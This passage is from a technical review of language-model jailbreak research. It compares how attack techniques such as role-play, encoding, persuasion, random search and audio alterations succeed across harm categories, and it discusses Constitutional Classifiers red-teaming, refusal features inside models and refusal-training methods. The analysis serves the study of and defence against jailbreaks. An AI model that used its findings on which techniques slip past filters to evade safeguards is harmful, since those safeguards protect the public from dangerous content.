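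They then looked for links between the alterations that worked and the topic of the request, such as whether faster speech worked better for requests about hacking. For recorded speech, they sorted successful alterations into five clusters and checked whether requests in the same cluster had similar meanings. For text, they asked language models to describe the successful and unsuccessful prompts. Neither method revealed a significant relationship, but both are exploratory, and neither gives a range for how large an interaction could still be.

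Another analysis by Hughes and colleagues comes closer to a formal test of interaction. They assembled 1,804 altered recordings, with equal numbers of successes and failures for each request, and trained a statistical model to predict success from the alteration settings and a numerical encoding of the original recording. Because of this balance, the encoding could improve predictions only by indicating which alterations suited which requests.

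Adding the encoding did not improve the prediction. The area under the curve, the chance that the prediction ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.65 with the encoding and 0.68 without it. The encoding had 512 numbers and the training set had only about 1,260 recordings, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest interaction.

Another of their results seems to point the other way. They applied 480 combinations of alterations to every spoken request, and no combination worked on more than 4% of requests against either of two Gemini models. Luck explains much of this apparently extreme interaction between technique and request, because replaying a recording that had succeeded produced a harmful response only 15% of the time. Luck doesn't explain all of it, since speeding up the recording by 10% before altering it cut that rate to roughly a tenth.

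The exact alteration therefore seems to matter for an individual request, but its effect does not seem to depend on the request's topic. This fits Zhou and Wang's finding that the best technique varies between requests. Differences between requests can average out over a category, so for random alterations the average success rate may be an adequate summary by category. The result is weak evidence about role-play and persuasion, because they change what a request appears to mean.

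Hughes and colleagues also found that the order of difficulty of requests was similar across language models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The correlations were lower, between 0.3 and 0.5, for a model with a different kind of defence. A request's difficulty thus depends partly on the request itself, but the guardrail can change it.

### Predicting one category from another

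Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, asked whether a model's responses to one category of prompts can predict its vulnerability in others. They sent 2,622 prompts in 12 categories, one of them harmless, to 82 language models from 24 providers. They then found the five models whose responses in one category were most similar to the target model's, and used those five models' success rates in another category to predict the target's.

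These predictions were more accurate than the average of all models, whichever category supplied the responses, and for most categories they were also more accurate than the average for models from the same provider. Responses to harmless prompts worked about as well as those from a typical harmful category. The results held whether the judge was a list of refusal phrases or GPT-4o-mini. Helm and colleagues suggest that the method captures a model's general behaviour rather than weaknesses in particular categories.

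If they are right, vulnerability is partly a general trait of the model, so a model that is vulnerable to fraud requests will tend to be vulnerable to weapons requests too. This would support separability between model and objective, but the method could also succeed without it.

The method can predict rates correctly even when model and objective interact strongly. Suppose half the models are weak only on fraud, the other half are weak only on weapons, and the two halves also differ in style. The method could then use a model's responses to harmless prompts to identify its half and predict both rates correctly. Helm and colleagues found some structure of this kind. Categories with similar subject matter produced similar patterns of resemblance among the models (correlation 0.65), whereas subject matter should make no difference if only a general trait mattered.

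The study is even less direct as evidence about techniques, because it pools many attacks without reporting results for each one. A model's overall vulnerability to fraud requests could be a good predictor of its vulnerability to weapons requests even if the relative effectiveness of role-play and encoding reversed between the two.

Helm and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. The copies differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Attack success ranged from 22% to 80% across the copies, so an evaluator who tests a model with one system prompt may get a very different grid of results with another.

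### Blocked requests under different system prompts

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with no system prompt and with five prompts describing personalities, such as conscientious or anxious. They use "operational state" to mean the condition that earlier instructions create in a model. Their three attacks included random search and a genetic attack. GPT-4 judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample of 100.

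Changing the system prompt could reverse which of two attack techniques succeeded more often. Against Llama 2 7B with no system prompt, the genetic attack succeeded on 16% of requests and random search on 2%. With a system prompt describing a conscientious personality, the genetic attack stayed at 16% but random search rose to 58%. Against Llama 3.1 8B, random search led in all six conditions, by 2 to 50 percentage points. Each rate comes from only 50 requests, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

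Park and colleagues broke down the results of random search attacks on Llama 2 7B by objective, using a larger set of 520 requests. They counted a request as blocked if the attack failed in all six conditions. Blocked requests were most common in the most serious categories.

| Category | Requests | Blocked in every condition | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | 12 | 67% | 39% to 86% |
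| Child endangerment | 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Malicious software | 162 | 12% | 8% to 18% |

The first two categories have few requests, but their results clearly differ from those for malicious software. Park and colleagues used the same technique throughout, so the comparison shows a difference between objectives, not an interaction between technique and objective. To test for an interaction, they would have to repeat the breakdown with at least one more attack and compare the gaps between categories.

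### Sorting the findings

None of these six studies reports a formal test of a technique-by-category interaction, and Ford and colleagues describe none either. The three grids also predate current models. They can show that interactions and crossovers occur, but not how common or large these effects are in the guardrails developers use now.

| Type of finding | Result | Strength of the evidence |
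|---|---|---|
| Difference between objectives | Random search failed in every condition on 67% of terrorism requests and 12% of malicious software requests (Park and colleagues) | Clear, but for one attack on one old model |
| Difference between objectives | Persuasion worked better on fraud and illegal activity than on hate, harassment and violence (Zeng and colleagues) | Suggestive, with three requests per category |
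| Interaction that keeps the ranking | Genetic search beat translation by 11 points in well-guarded categories and 52 in weakly guarded ones (Chu and colleagues) | Large, but partly due to a small model's trouble with the language |
| Interaction, ranking uncertain | Logical appeal did better on legal practice than on political campaigning, and emotional appeal did the reverse (Zeng and colleagues) | Weak, with three requests per category and a pair picked from thousands |
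| Crossover | Random search trailed genetic search by 18 points in well-guarded categories and led by 18 in weakly guarded ones (Chu and colleagues) | Fairly strong for Llama 3.1, but found after the fact |
| Crossover with plain requests | Attacks raised success where plain requests seldom worked and lowered it where they often did (Chu and colleagues; Chen and colleagues) | Consistent across studies, though some of the requests were borderline or harmless |

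## Finding out why an interaction occurs

How to fix an interaction depends on its cause. If a filter does not cover fraud, more refusal training on weapons will not help. If a technique merely garbles the answers in one category, the guardrail may not need fixing. After using human labels to confirm that the judge did not create the interaction, an evaluator can look for four causes.

| Cause | Pattern in the grid | Check |
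|---|---|---|
| Uneven refusal training | A technique fails in categories where developers trained against it and works in others | Move the training examples to another category and see whether the weak cell moves too |
| A framing that suits only some objectives | A story or argument works where it is plausible and fails elsewhere | Rewrite the framing to suit an objective where it failed |
| A technique that the model cannot follow, or that degrades its answers | The technique does worst where a useful answer must be long and exact | Apply the technique to harmless questions |
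| A filter that covers only some objectives | Most techniques fail together in the covered categories, and the few that evade the filter stand out | Switch the filter off, or record which part of the guardrail blocked each response |

### Telling the causes apart

Models often refuse some kinds of harm more reliably than others. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) could use only seven of 11 harm categories, because its models refused at most 80% of the requests in the other four. Uneven training may weaken every technique in a category equally, which produces no interaction. An interaction appears when the training examples pair techniques with objectives unevenly, for instance if all the role-play examples concern fraud. To check, a developer can train two copies of the model, one with role-play examples about fraud and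 the other with the same number about weapons. If each copy is weak in the category its examples left out, training caused the interaction.

The plausibility of a framing matters most for role-play and persuasion, which give the model a reason to answer. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, logical appeal worked better on the unauthorized practice of law than on political campaigning, perhaps because people often have good reasons to ask about the law. The UK AI Security Institute notes that categories with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend. Encoding gives no reason for the request, so it should show little of this pattern. An evaluator can ask people who have not seen the results to rate how plausible each framing is for each objective, then write a better framing for the combinations that failed. If the new framing succeeds with the same request, the old framing caused the failure.

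Some techniques fail because the model cannot do what they require. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that break up the request and disguise the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under the first attack and to 49% under the second. Guessing would score 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

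An attack like that could ruin technical instructions but still produce usable hate speech, so the interaction should shrink if the evaluator scores compliance instead of usefulness. The interaction may also differ between models, since a more capable model can follow instructions that confuse a weaker one. Harmless questions should match the harmful requests in difficulty and subject, because a technique that makes chemistry answers worse may not affect essays.

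Filters need some arithmetic. A harmful answer reaches the attacker only if the model produces it and the filter misses it, so:

success rate = share of attempts where the model gives a harmful answer × share of those answers that the filter misses

The table applies this formula to the first invented grid from the opening section, in which technique and objective are separable. The last two columns add a filter that covers only weapons.

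| | Fraud | Weapons, no filter | Weapons, filter stops 90% of all harmful answers | Weapons, filter stops 95% for role-play and 50% for encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 70% | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Encoding | 50% | 30% | 3% | 15% |

A filter that works equally well against both techniques shrinks role-play's lead on weapons from 20 points to 2. The interaction is large in percentage points but much smaller in log-odds, and role-play still ranks first. The ranking reverses only if the filter catches one technique more often than the other. A reversal in a filtered category is therefore a reason to look for a technique that the filter catches less often.

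Several causes can affect the same cell, so the order of the checks matters. For developers, the easiest check is to switch off a filter and rerun the existing prompts. Outside testers usually cannot switch off the filter, but a response that stops partway through is a sign that a filter blocked it. Testing harmless questions and rewriting framings take more work, and retraining takes the most. Adding refusal examples can repair a weak cell whatever the cause, so a successful repair does not prove that uneven training made it weak.

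### Constitutional Classifiers and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example of a filter with limited coverage. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers placed around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An input classifier checks the prompt, and an output classifier scores the response as the model writes it and can stop it at any point. Anthropic trained both on examples a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the version red-teamers attacked, the list concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

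The classifiers were built to stop universal jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues define as prompting strategies that reliably get past the guardrail on the vast majority of requests in one domain and yield detailed, specific answers. They focus on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need correct help with most of them. A strategy that works on every question about chemical weapons would count as universal even if it failed on fraud.

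Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system and estimates that 183 were active. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and the best estimate is 4,720. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding one strategy that would get the system to answer ten CBRN questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high on a checklist of expected details as a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

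None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. But the system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, built to block chemical-weapons content, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

The ten questions differed greatly in difficulty. Four reports answered the hardest, and more than 30 answered the easiest. These counts alone do not establish an interaction, and a table of which questions each report answered would be more informative. If the order of difficulty is the same for every technique, the four reports that answered the hardest question should have answered nearly all the others. If several of the four failed on the easiest question, technique and question probably interact.

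Scoring may explain some of the difference between questions. The best reports mostly reworded the questions to sound harmless or drew out very long answers that gained points because of their length. Some checklists may have been easier to satisfy this way than others. The successful reports didn't use several well-known techniques that work on models without classifiers, which suggests that the classifiers changed which techniques were worth using.

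Sharma and colleagues also reran a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts with different parts of the guardrail in place.

| Guardrail | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even with no guardrail, most of these prompts failed, probably because the red-teamers had changed the questions so much that the answers no longer addressed the originals. An evaluator who tested only the complete system would credit the guardrail with all of those failures. Refusal training made little difference to the rest, while the two classifiers together cut success by a factor of about 28. A grid with one column for CBRN weapons and another for fraud would compare two very different guardrails.

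The 2026 successor addresses a weakness that red-teamers found in the original. The original's output classifier examined the response without the prompt, so attackers could disguise an answer to look harmless on its own. The new system judges the response together with the prompt. A linear probe, which is a classifier that uses the model's internal activity and takes little compute, monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

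Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system over an estimated 1,736 hours, this time with eight CBRN questions. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. No attack got answers to all eight. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design. The new system may well be stronger, but a count of one is weak evidence. If the two systems were equally vulnerable per attempt, the new one would do at least this well about one time in seven.

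The weakness in the original filter can also combine with a second cause, a loss of accuracy, to produce a crossover. A technique that disguises the answer can get past a filter but may make the answer much less accurate. It could therefore beat role-play in a filtered category and lose to it in an unfiltered one, where the disguise doesn't help.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute also suggest that protection is uneven. One model took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other requests. In a comparison of two models released six months apart, experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak the older model for biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The newer model took them more than seven hours and required a new and complex attack. The institute reports much more limited progress outside biology. Protection also varied within a misuse category, and systems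 answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

A filter for biology alone would produce these times, but so could extra refusal training on biology. To tell the two explanations apart, the testers would have to try the same techniques in both categories with the filter on and off.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the dollar cost of chemical, biological and cyber attacks on four frontier models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For Grok 4.5, it developed an attack that worked in every domain for $58, and one for cyber alone for $24. An attack that must work in every domain can never cost less than one that must work in a single domain, so the lower price does not show that cyber was the weakest. Separate prices for chemistry and biology would let readers compare the three domains.

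### Recognising harm, refusing and producing the answer

An interaction can also arise inside the model, without a filter. Detecting that a request is harmful and refusing it appear to be partly separate steps, so two techniques may defeat the same model in different ways.

Yeo and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study these steps in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often match a feature to a concept, such as violence or drugs, and strengthen or weaken it to see how the output changes.

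For each of seven harm categories, Yeo and colleagues looked for the features that most influenced whether the model began to refuse. Gemma had seven features that were influential in every category and Llama had ten, while other features were influential only in some categories. Suppressing the shared features made the models comply in every category, and it worked better than suppressing the features specific to each category. The researchers concluded that the shared features produce refusal, while the specific ones represent kinds of harm.

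They then tested whether the harm features activate the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing 100 times as many random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Recognising harm therefore seems to trigger refusal, and some training methods try to strengthen this link.

Successful jailbreaks weakened both sets of features. Yeo and colleagues took harmful requests disguised as innocent ones, had GPT-4o restate them plainly, and kept those that the models refused when stated plainly. The table shows how much less active the features were in the disguised versions than in the plain ones.

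| Model | Outcome of the disguised request | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Model complied | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Model refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Model complied | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Model refused | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, the successful requests had little effect on the harm features, so the model may still have detected the harm without acting on it. In Gemma, they affected both. The same technique can therefore work differently in different models.

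One weakness of this study is that it sorts features by how many categories they appear in. A feature that represents harm in general would appear in all seven and count as a refusal feature, so some of the apparent effect on refusal could be an effect on harm recognition.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined a further step, in which the model writes the harmful answer. They estimated how much each weight (one of the billions of numbers that make up a model) contributes to harmful answers, then set those that contributed most to zero, sparing any that also mattered for harmless tasks. Zeroing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in an eight-billion-weight model, sharply reduced harmful answers, even when they had also disabled refusal.

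Orgad and colleagues found that the weights they identified using one type of harmful request also helped produce other types of harmful content. For example, when they removed the weights identified using malware requests, the models produced much less hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. They excluded requests that belonged to both the category used to identify the weights and the category being tested. The altered models could still detect harmful requests, explain the danger and refuse, and those abilities relied on largely different weights.

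This makes the writing step a less likely source of differences between objectives, at least in the Llama and Qwen models that Orgad and colleagues tested. The step could still contribute, because a model may know more about malware than about weapons, and removing these weights left most of the models' knowledge in place.

### One refusal step or several

It is less clear whether refusal itself is a single step. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven kinds of refusal in three models with seven to nine billion weights. Six concerned safety or content policy. The others included refusals of incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that the model should have answered.

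For each kind, they averaged the model's internal activity over 32 prompts that it should refuse and subtracted the average over 32 harmless prompts. The difference is a pattern of activity, called a direction, that distinguishes the two groups. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The eleven directions in Gemma 2 9B typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlapped but were clearly different.

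Adding any of these directions to the model's activity, called steering, had nearly the same effect. At the strength reported for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. The test set was built so that the model refused 50% of each without steering. The directions differed mainly in the style of the refusal, such as a warning about harm or a statement that the model lacks a body. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences, but refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together at lower strengths.

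Removing a direction gave a different result. In Gemma, removing a direction computed from one kind turned between 0% and 14% of refusals of harmful prompts into non-refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds did so for 81%. In Llama, the figures were 14% to 39% for the single-kind directions and 70% for the mixed one. In Qwen, they were 1% to 74% and 87%.

The removal results are more relevant to jailbreaks than the steering results, because a jailbreak has to remove a refusal. They suggest that different kinds of refusal share a component that the direction for any single kind captures poorly. But Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals on some sets of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures for single directions. How much the different kinds of refusal have in common seems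 to depend on the prompts.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, give evidence against a single refusal step. They compared how Gemma 2 9B refuses harmful requests with how it refuses questions about itself, such as what its system prompt says. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of only 0.25. Suppressing 250 features linked to harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Suppressing features linked to questions about the model cut refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%.

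Each figure comes from only 10 to 20 prompts, and in many cases where the model stopped refusing questions about itself, it gave evasive replies instead of real answers. The comparison is between a harmful request and a question about the model, so requests about fraud and weapons might still share a refusal step.

Attack techniques also seem to differ in how they affect a model's internal activity. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, presented at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2025, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested 35 attack methods on 300 harmful requests and five open-weight models. They trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, to predict whether an attack would succeed. For attack methods in their training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% of the time for three of the models.

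When Kirch and colleagues trained a probe without one attack method and then tested it on that method, accuracy averaged under 70% in most cases and often fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Probes transferred better to unseen methods in a Mistral model with little safety training. The researchers conclude that different methods exploit different internal structures.

Some of this failure has a simpler explanation. Success rates varied widely between methods. The median was between 2% and 26%, depending on the model, while the best method on Mistral succeeded more than 90% of the time. The training data contained equal numbers of successes and failures overall, but apparently not for each method, so a probe could score well by identifying the method, which wouldn't help with a new one. Balancing successes and failures within each method would remove this shortcut. Kirch and colleagues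 also tried every method on every request, so anyone who sorted the 300 requests into harm categories could use their data to test for an interaction directly.

### Does a shared refusal step make a technique separable?

These studies suggest that a technique that acts on a refusal step shared by all objectives should have the same effect on each of them, making its effect separable from the objective's. The effect of a technique that acts on harm recognition should depend on the objective, because the model represents fraud and weapons differently. None of the studies tested this hypothesis.

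A small invented example shows what the hypothesis requires. Suppose the log-odds that a plain request succeeds are 1 minus the strength of the harm the model recognises, and that this strength is 3 for fraud and 5 for weapons. One technique weakens the shared refusal step, which adds 2 to the log-odds. Another halves the strength of the recognised harm.

| | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12% | 2% |
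| Technique that weakens refusal | 50% | 12% |
| Technique that halves recognised harm | 38% | 18% |

The technique that weakens refusal adds 2 to the log-odds for both fraud and weapons, so its effect on that scale doesn't depend on the objective. The other technique adds half the recognised harm, which is 1.5 for fraud and 2.5 for weapons. The two techniques therefore cross over, although neither was designed for a particular objective. This is the kind of rank-one interaction described earlier, in which a technique score is multiplied by an objective score.

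The example also exposes a gap in the hypothesis. A technique that halved the activity of the shared refusal step, instead of subtracting a fixed amount, would weaken strong refusals more than weak ones. It would therefore interact with the objective, even though every objective uses the same step. Conversely, a technique that lowered recognised harm by the same amount for every objective would be separable. Whether a technique is separable therefore depends on whether its effect is the same size for every objective, and knowing which step it affects is not enough to establish that.

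The evidence is mixed even on whether techniques can be sorted this way. The features that Yeo and colleagues found in all seven categories and the mixed direction of Joad and colleagues both support a shared step. In Hughes and colleagues' study, the success of random alterations showed no clear link to the topic of the request. The hypothesis would predict this for a technique that acts on refusal, but nobody has measured which step the alterations affect. But single refusal directions transferred poorly, and the disguised requests in Gemma weakened harm recognition and refusal together. Most real techniques may affect both steps to some degree.

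Researchers could test the hypothesis on an open-weight model with no filter. They would use one set of requests to measure how far each technique lowers harm features and refusal features, without defining either kind of feature by how widely it is shared. They would then run a fully crossed grid on new requests and score only whether the model complied, so that degraded answers did not affect the result. If the hypothesis is right, the interaction's standard deviation in log-odds, τ, should be close to zero for techniques that mainly lower refusal features and clearly larger for those that mainly lower harm features. If τ were similar in both groups, with intervals narrow enough to exclude a substantial difference, the hypothesis would be wrong.

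Another test needs no jailbreak prompts. The tester could partly remove the mixed refusal direction from the model, at a strength that keeps success rates well away from 0% and 100%, and add the results to the grid as another row beside the plain requests. If the removal raised the log-odds of success much more for fraud requests than for weapons requests, even a direct attack on the supposedly shared step would not be separable, and the hypothesis would fail for that model.

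## Choosing refusal training data and testing unseen combinations

A developer can try to repair weak cells in a grid with refusal training, but must first decide which pairings of technique and objective to write examples for. At 100 examples per cell, covering all 121 cells of an eleven-by-eleven grid takes 12,100 examples. If the model learns techniques and objectives separately, 2,100 examples covering 21 cells may be enough, for instance role-play with all eleven objectives and fraud with all eleven techniques.

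The smaller plan relies on the model to combine what it learns about encoding from fraud requests with what it learns about weapons from role-play requests. If the model doesn't, as many as 100 cells may stay weak.

### Separable attacks do not guarantee separable learning

A grid measured before training shows how well attacks work on the current model, but not how far the model will generalize from new examples. Suppose a developer starts with the first invented grid from the opening section, in which technique and objective are separable, and trains the model on every pairing except encoding with weapons.

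| | Fraud, before | Weapons, before | Fraud, after | Weapons, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 70% | 50% | 5% | 3% |
| Encoding | 50% | 30% | 4% | 28% (untrained) |

After training, role-play leads encoding by one point on fraud but trails it by 25 on weapons, so training has created a crossover. Training may also remove an interaction if it teaches the model to recognise harm however the attacker presents it. The developer therefore needs to measure a second grid after training.

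### Covering every cell

The most direct strategy is to write training examples for every pairing of technique and objective. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, came close by pairing them at random. They collected jailbreaks that real users had typed into chatbots and used GPT-4 to extract 5,688 distinct tactics. GPT-4 also wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories. Language models then rewrote these requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics each time.

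Tactics this narrow create about 74,000 pairings of tactic and category. One training run used 50,000 of the rewritten requests. If they averaged 4.5 tactics each and all tactics were equally common, each pairing would have appeared about three times. If the tactics were grouped into a few families, such as role-play, each pairing would have many more examples.

The dataset also has two kinds of harmless request. Some sound dangerous, and others are written like jailbreaks. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different mixtures of the four types.

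| Safety examples in training | Success rate, plain harmful requests | Success rate, harmful requests with techniques | Harmless jailbreak-style requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Requests with techniques, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only, plain and with techniques | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
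| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on plain harmful requests gave little protection against attack techniques. Training on requests that used techniques gave only partial protection against plain requests, so training data built from a grid of techniques and objectives also needs plain requests.

The 1.7% in the last row comes from test requests that the researchers made in the same way as the training requests, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar techniques. A harder test used a separate collection of jailbreak templates written by people, which succeeded 66.0% of the time without safety examples, 14.0% with all four types and 36.7% with harmful examples only. Leaving out the harmless examples therefore made the model worse at resisting unfamiliar templates, as well as more likely to refuse harmless requests. Perhaps a model that sees harmful and harmless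 requests in the same style has to learn how their content differs. The harmful-only mixture may also have contained fewer examples overall, which could explain part of the difference.

Full coverage takes a lot of data. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that adding 2,000 safety examples helped considerably, but that the model needed up to 60,000 to respond appropriately to more than 95% of harmful and harmless requests.

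### Choosing cells by measured weakness

A team with a smaller budget can concentrate on the cells where attacks succeed most often, weighted by how severe the harm would be. If the team counts a harmful answer about weapons as three times as bad as one about fraud, the success rates in the invented crossover grid become these weighted scores:

| | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 90 × 1 = 90 | 30 × 3 = 90 |
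| Encoding | 30 × 1 = 30 | 50 × 3 = 150 |

Encoded weapons requests therefore come first. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the team should set them before seeing the results.

Teams should rank cells by their shrunken estimates and retest with new requests. Otherwise, a cell that only looked weak by chance will seem to improve after training.

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, tested a different way to choose a small number of examples. They argue that the usual technique names are a poor guide because a model may process two differently worded attacks similarly. They gathered 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded the activity each prompt produced in the middle of Mistral 7B, which has had little safety training. When they plotted this activity in two dimensions, prompts from different families overlapped substantially, though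 they might separate in other dimensions.

The researchers then selected 50 to 100 prompts that were as far apart as possible in the model's activity, trained the model to refuse them, and compared the result with training on randomly chosen prompts. They tested each version on two sets of 2,000 harmful prompts and counted refusals.

| Training prompts | WildJailbreak (Jiang and colleagues' test set), chosen by activity | WildJailbreak, random | Second test set, chosen by activity | Second test set, random |
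|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

Choosing prompts by activity did better than choosing at random in all twelve comparisons, but the gains were small. On WildJailbreak, 70 chosen prompts worked as well as 80 random ones. On the second set, the advantage was equal to only two or three extra prompts. Even the best version refused just a quarter of the WildJailbreak prompts, so a team that can add a few more examples will gain more from them than from choosing carefully.

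Kang and colleagues did not choose prompts by how often they succeeded, so their experiment does not test selecting training data by measured weakness. It suggests that teams should check whether two techniques listed as separate rows of a grid actually affect the model differently before collecting examples of both. The comparison counts only refusals of harmful prompts, so it cannot show whether either version became more likely to refuse harmless ones.

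### Training the model to reason about the request

Ordinary refusal training can teach a model to rely on superficial features of plain requests, which an attack technique then changes. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to work out whether a request was harmful before answering.

They call the method Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. The researchers gave GPT-4o harmful requests with guidelines for reasoning step by step, reflecting on each step, scoring its safety and basing the final answer on the score. They kept only the responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. They then removed the guidelines and trained Llama 3.1 models to produce the same reasoning from the request alone. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same requests with ordinary refusals.

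The main training set had 5,000 plain harmful requests and 30,000 helpful instructions. It covered only the plain row of the grid, so every technique in the test was new. The table shows attack success rates for models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

| Technique | 8B, ordinary refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, ordinary refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
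| Jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past-tense rewording | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

Reasoning helped against every technique. It stopped the cipher completely, but persuasion still succeeded about four times in ten. The researchers used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to filter the reasoning examples and to score the tests, which may have favoured the reasoning models somewhat.

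Adding more ordinary refusals was not a reliable alternative, because it strengthened the smaller model against some attack techniques and weakened it against others. When the training data included 5,000 harmful requests instead of 800, along with more helpful instructions, the attack success rate fell from 7.5% to 3.5% for plain requests and from 66% to 50% for past-tense rewording. But it rose from 84% to 92% for persuasion and from 31.5% to 45.5% for templates.

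Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary refusal training leaves useful knowledge unused. When they sampled 64 responses to each persuasion prompt from the smaller model and used the best one, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 32%. This drop may not require much knowledge, though, because a model that refused at random 2% of the time would have a 73% chance of refusing at least once in 64 attempts.

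The reasoning models also benefited from instructions aimed at a particular weakness. An automated attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt succeeded 68% of the time against the 8B reasoning model. Adding a guideline about invented roles and scenarios at inference time cut this to 14%, but with the same guideline the attack still succeeded 96% of the time against the ordinary refusal model. The researchers wrote the guideline after reading successful examples of these attacks, so the 14% is evidence that it repaired a known weakness, not that it generalizes to a new technique.

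### Linking harm recognition to refusal

A more direct strategy changes the model's internal activity, where signals for harm and refusal are partly separate. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce the two signals together. Their method, harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, penalises a model if either signal is weak on a harmful request or strong on a harmless one. The penalty applies both after the model has read the prompt and while it writes the response, because in some models the harm signal appears only after they have begun to produce harmful text.

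The researchers compared coupling with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B and its refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Training | Automated rewriting | Persuasion | Nested fiction | Code | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
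| Coupling | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning worked well against three techniques but made the code technique, which disguises a request as a programming task, more successful. The same happened with Qwen 2.5 7B, where the code technique's success rate rose from 41.7% to 50.5%. The average improved greatly in both models, so a team that looked only at the average would have missed this increase.

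Coupling defended better against the code technique, but that technique still succeeded far more often than the others. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the fact that coupling can only strengthen signals the model already produces. The code prompts produced almost no signal for harm or refusal. They suggest including examples of such a technique when identifying the two signals. Adding a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses cut the code technique's success rate to 6.0% on Llama, but on Qwen it made the other three techniques more successful than they were with coupling alone.

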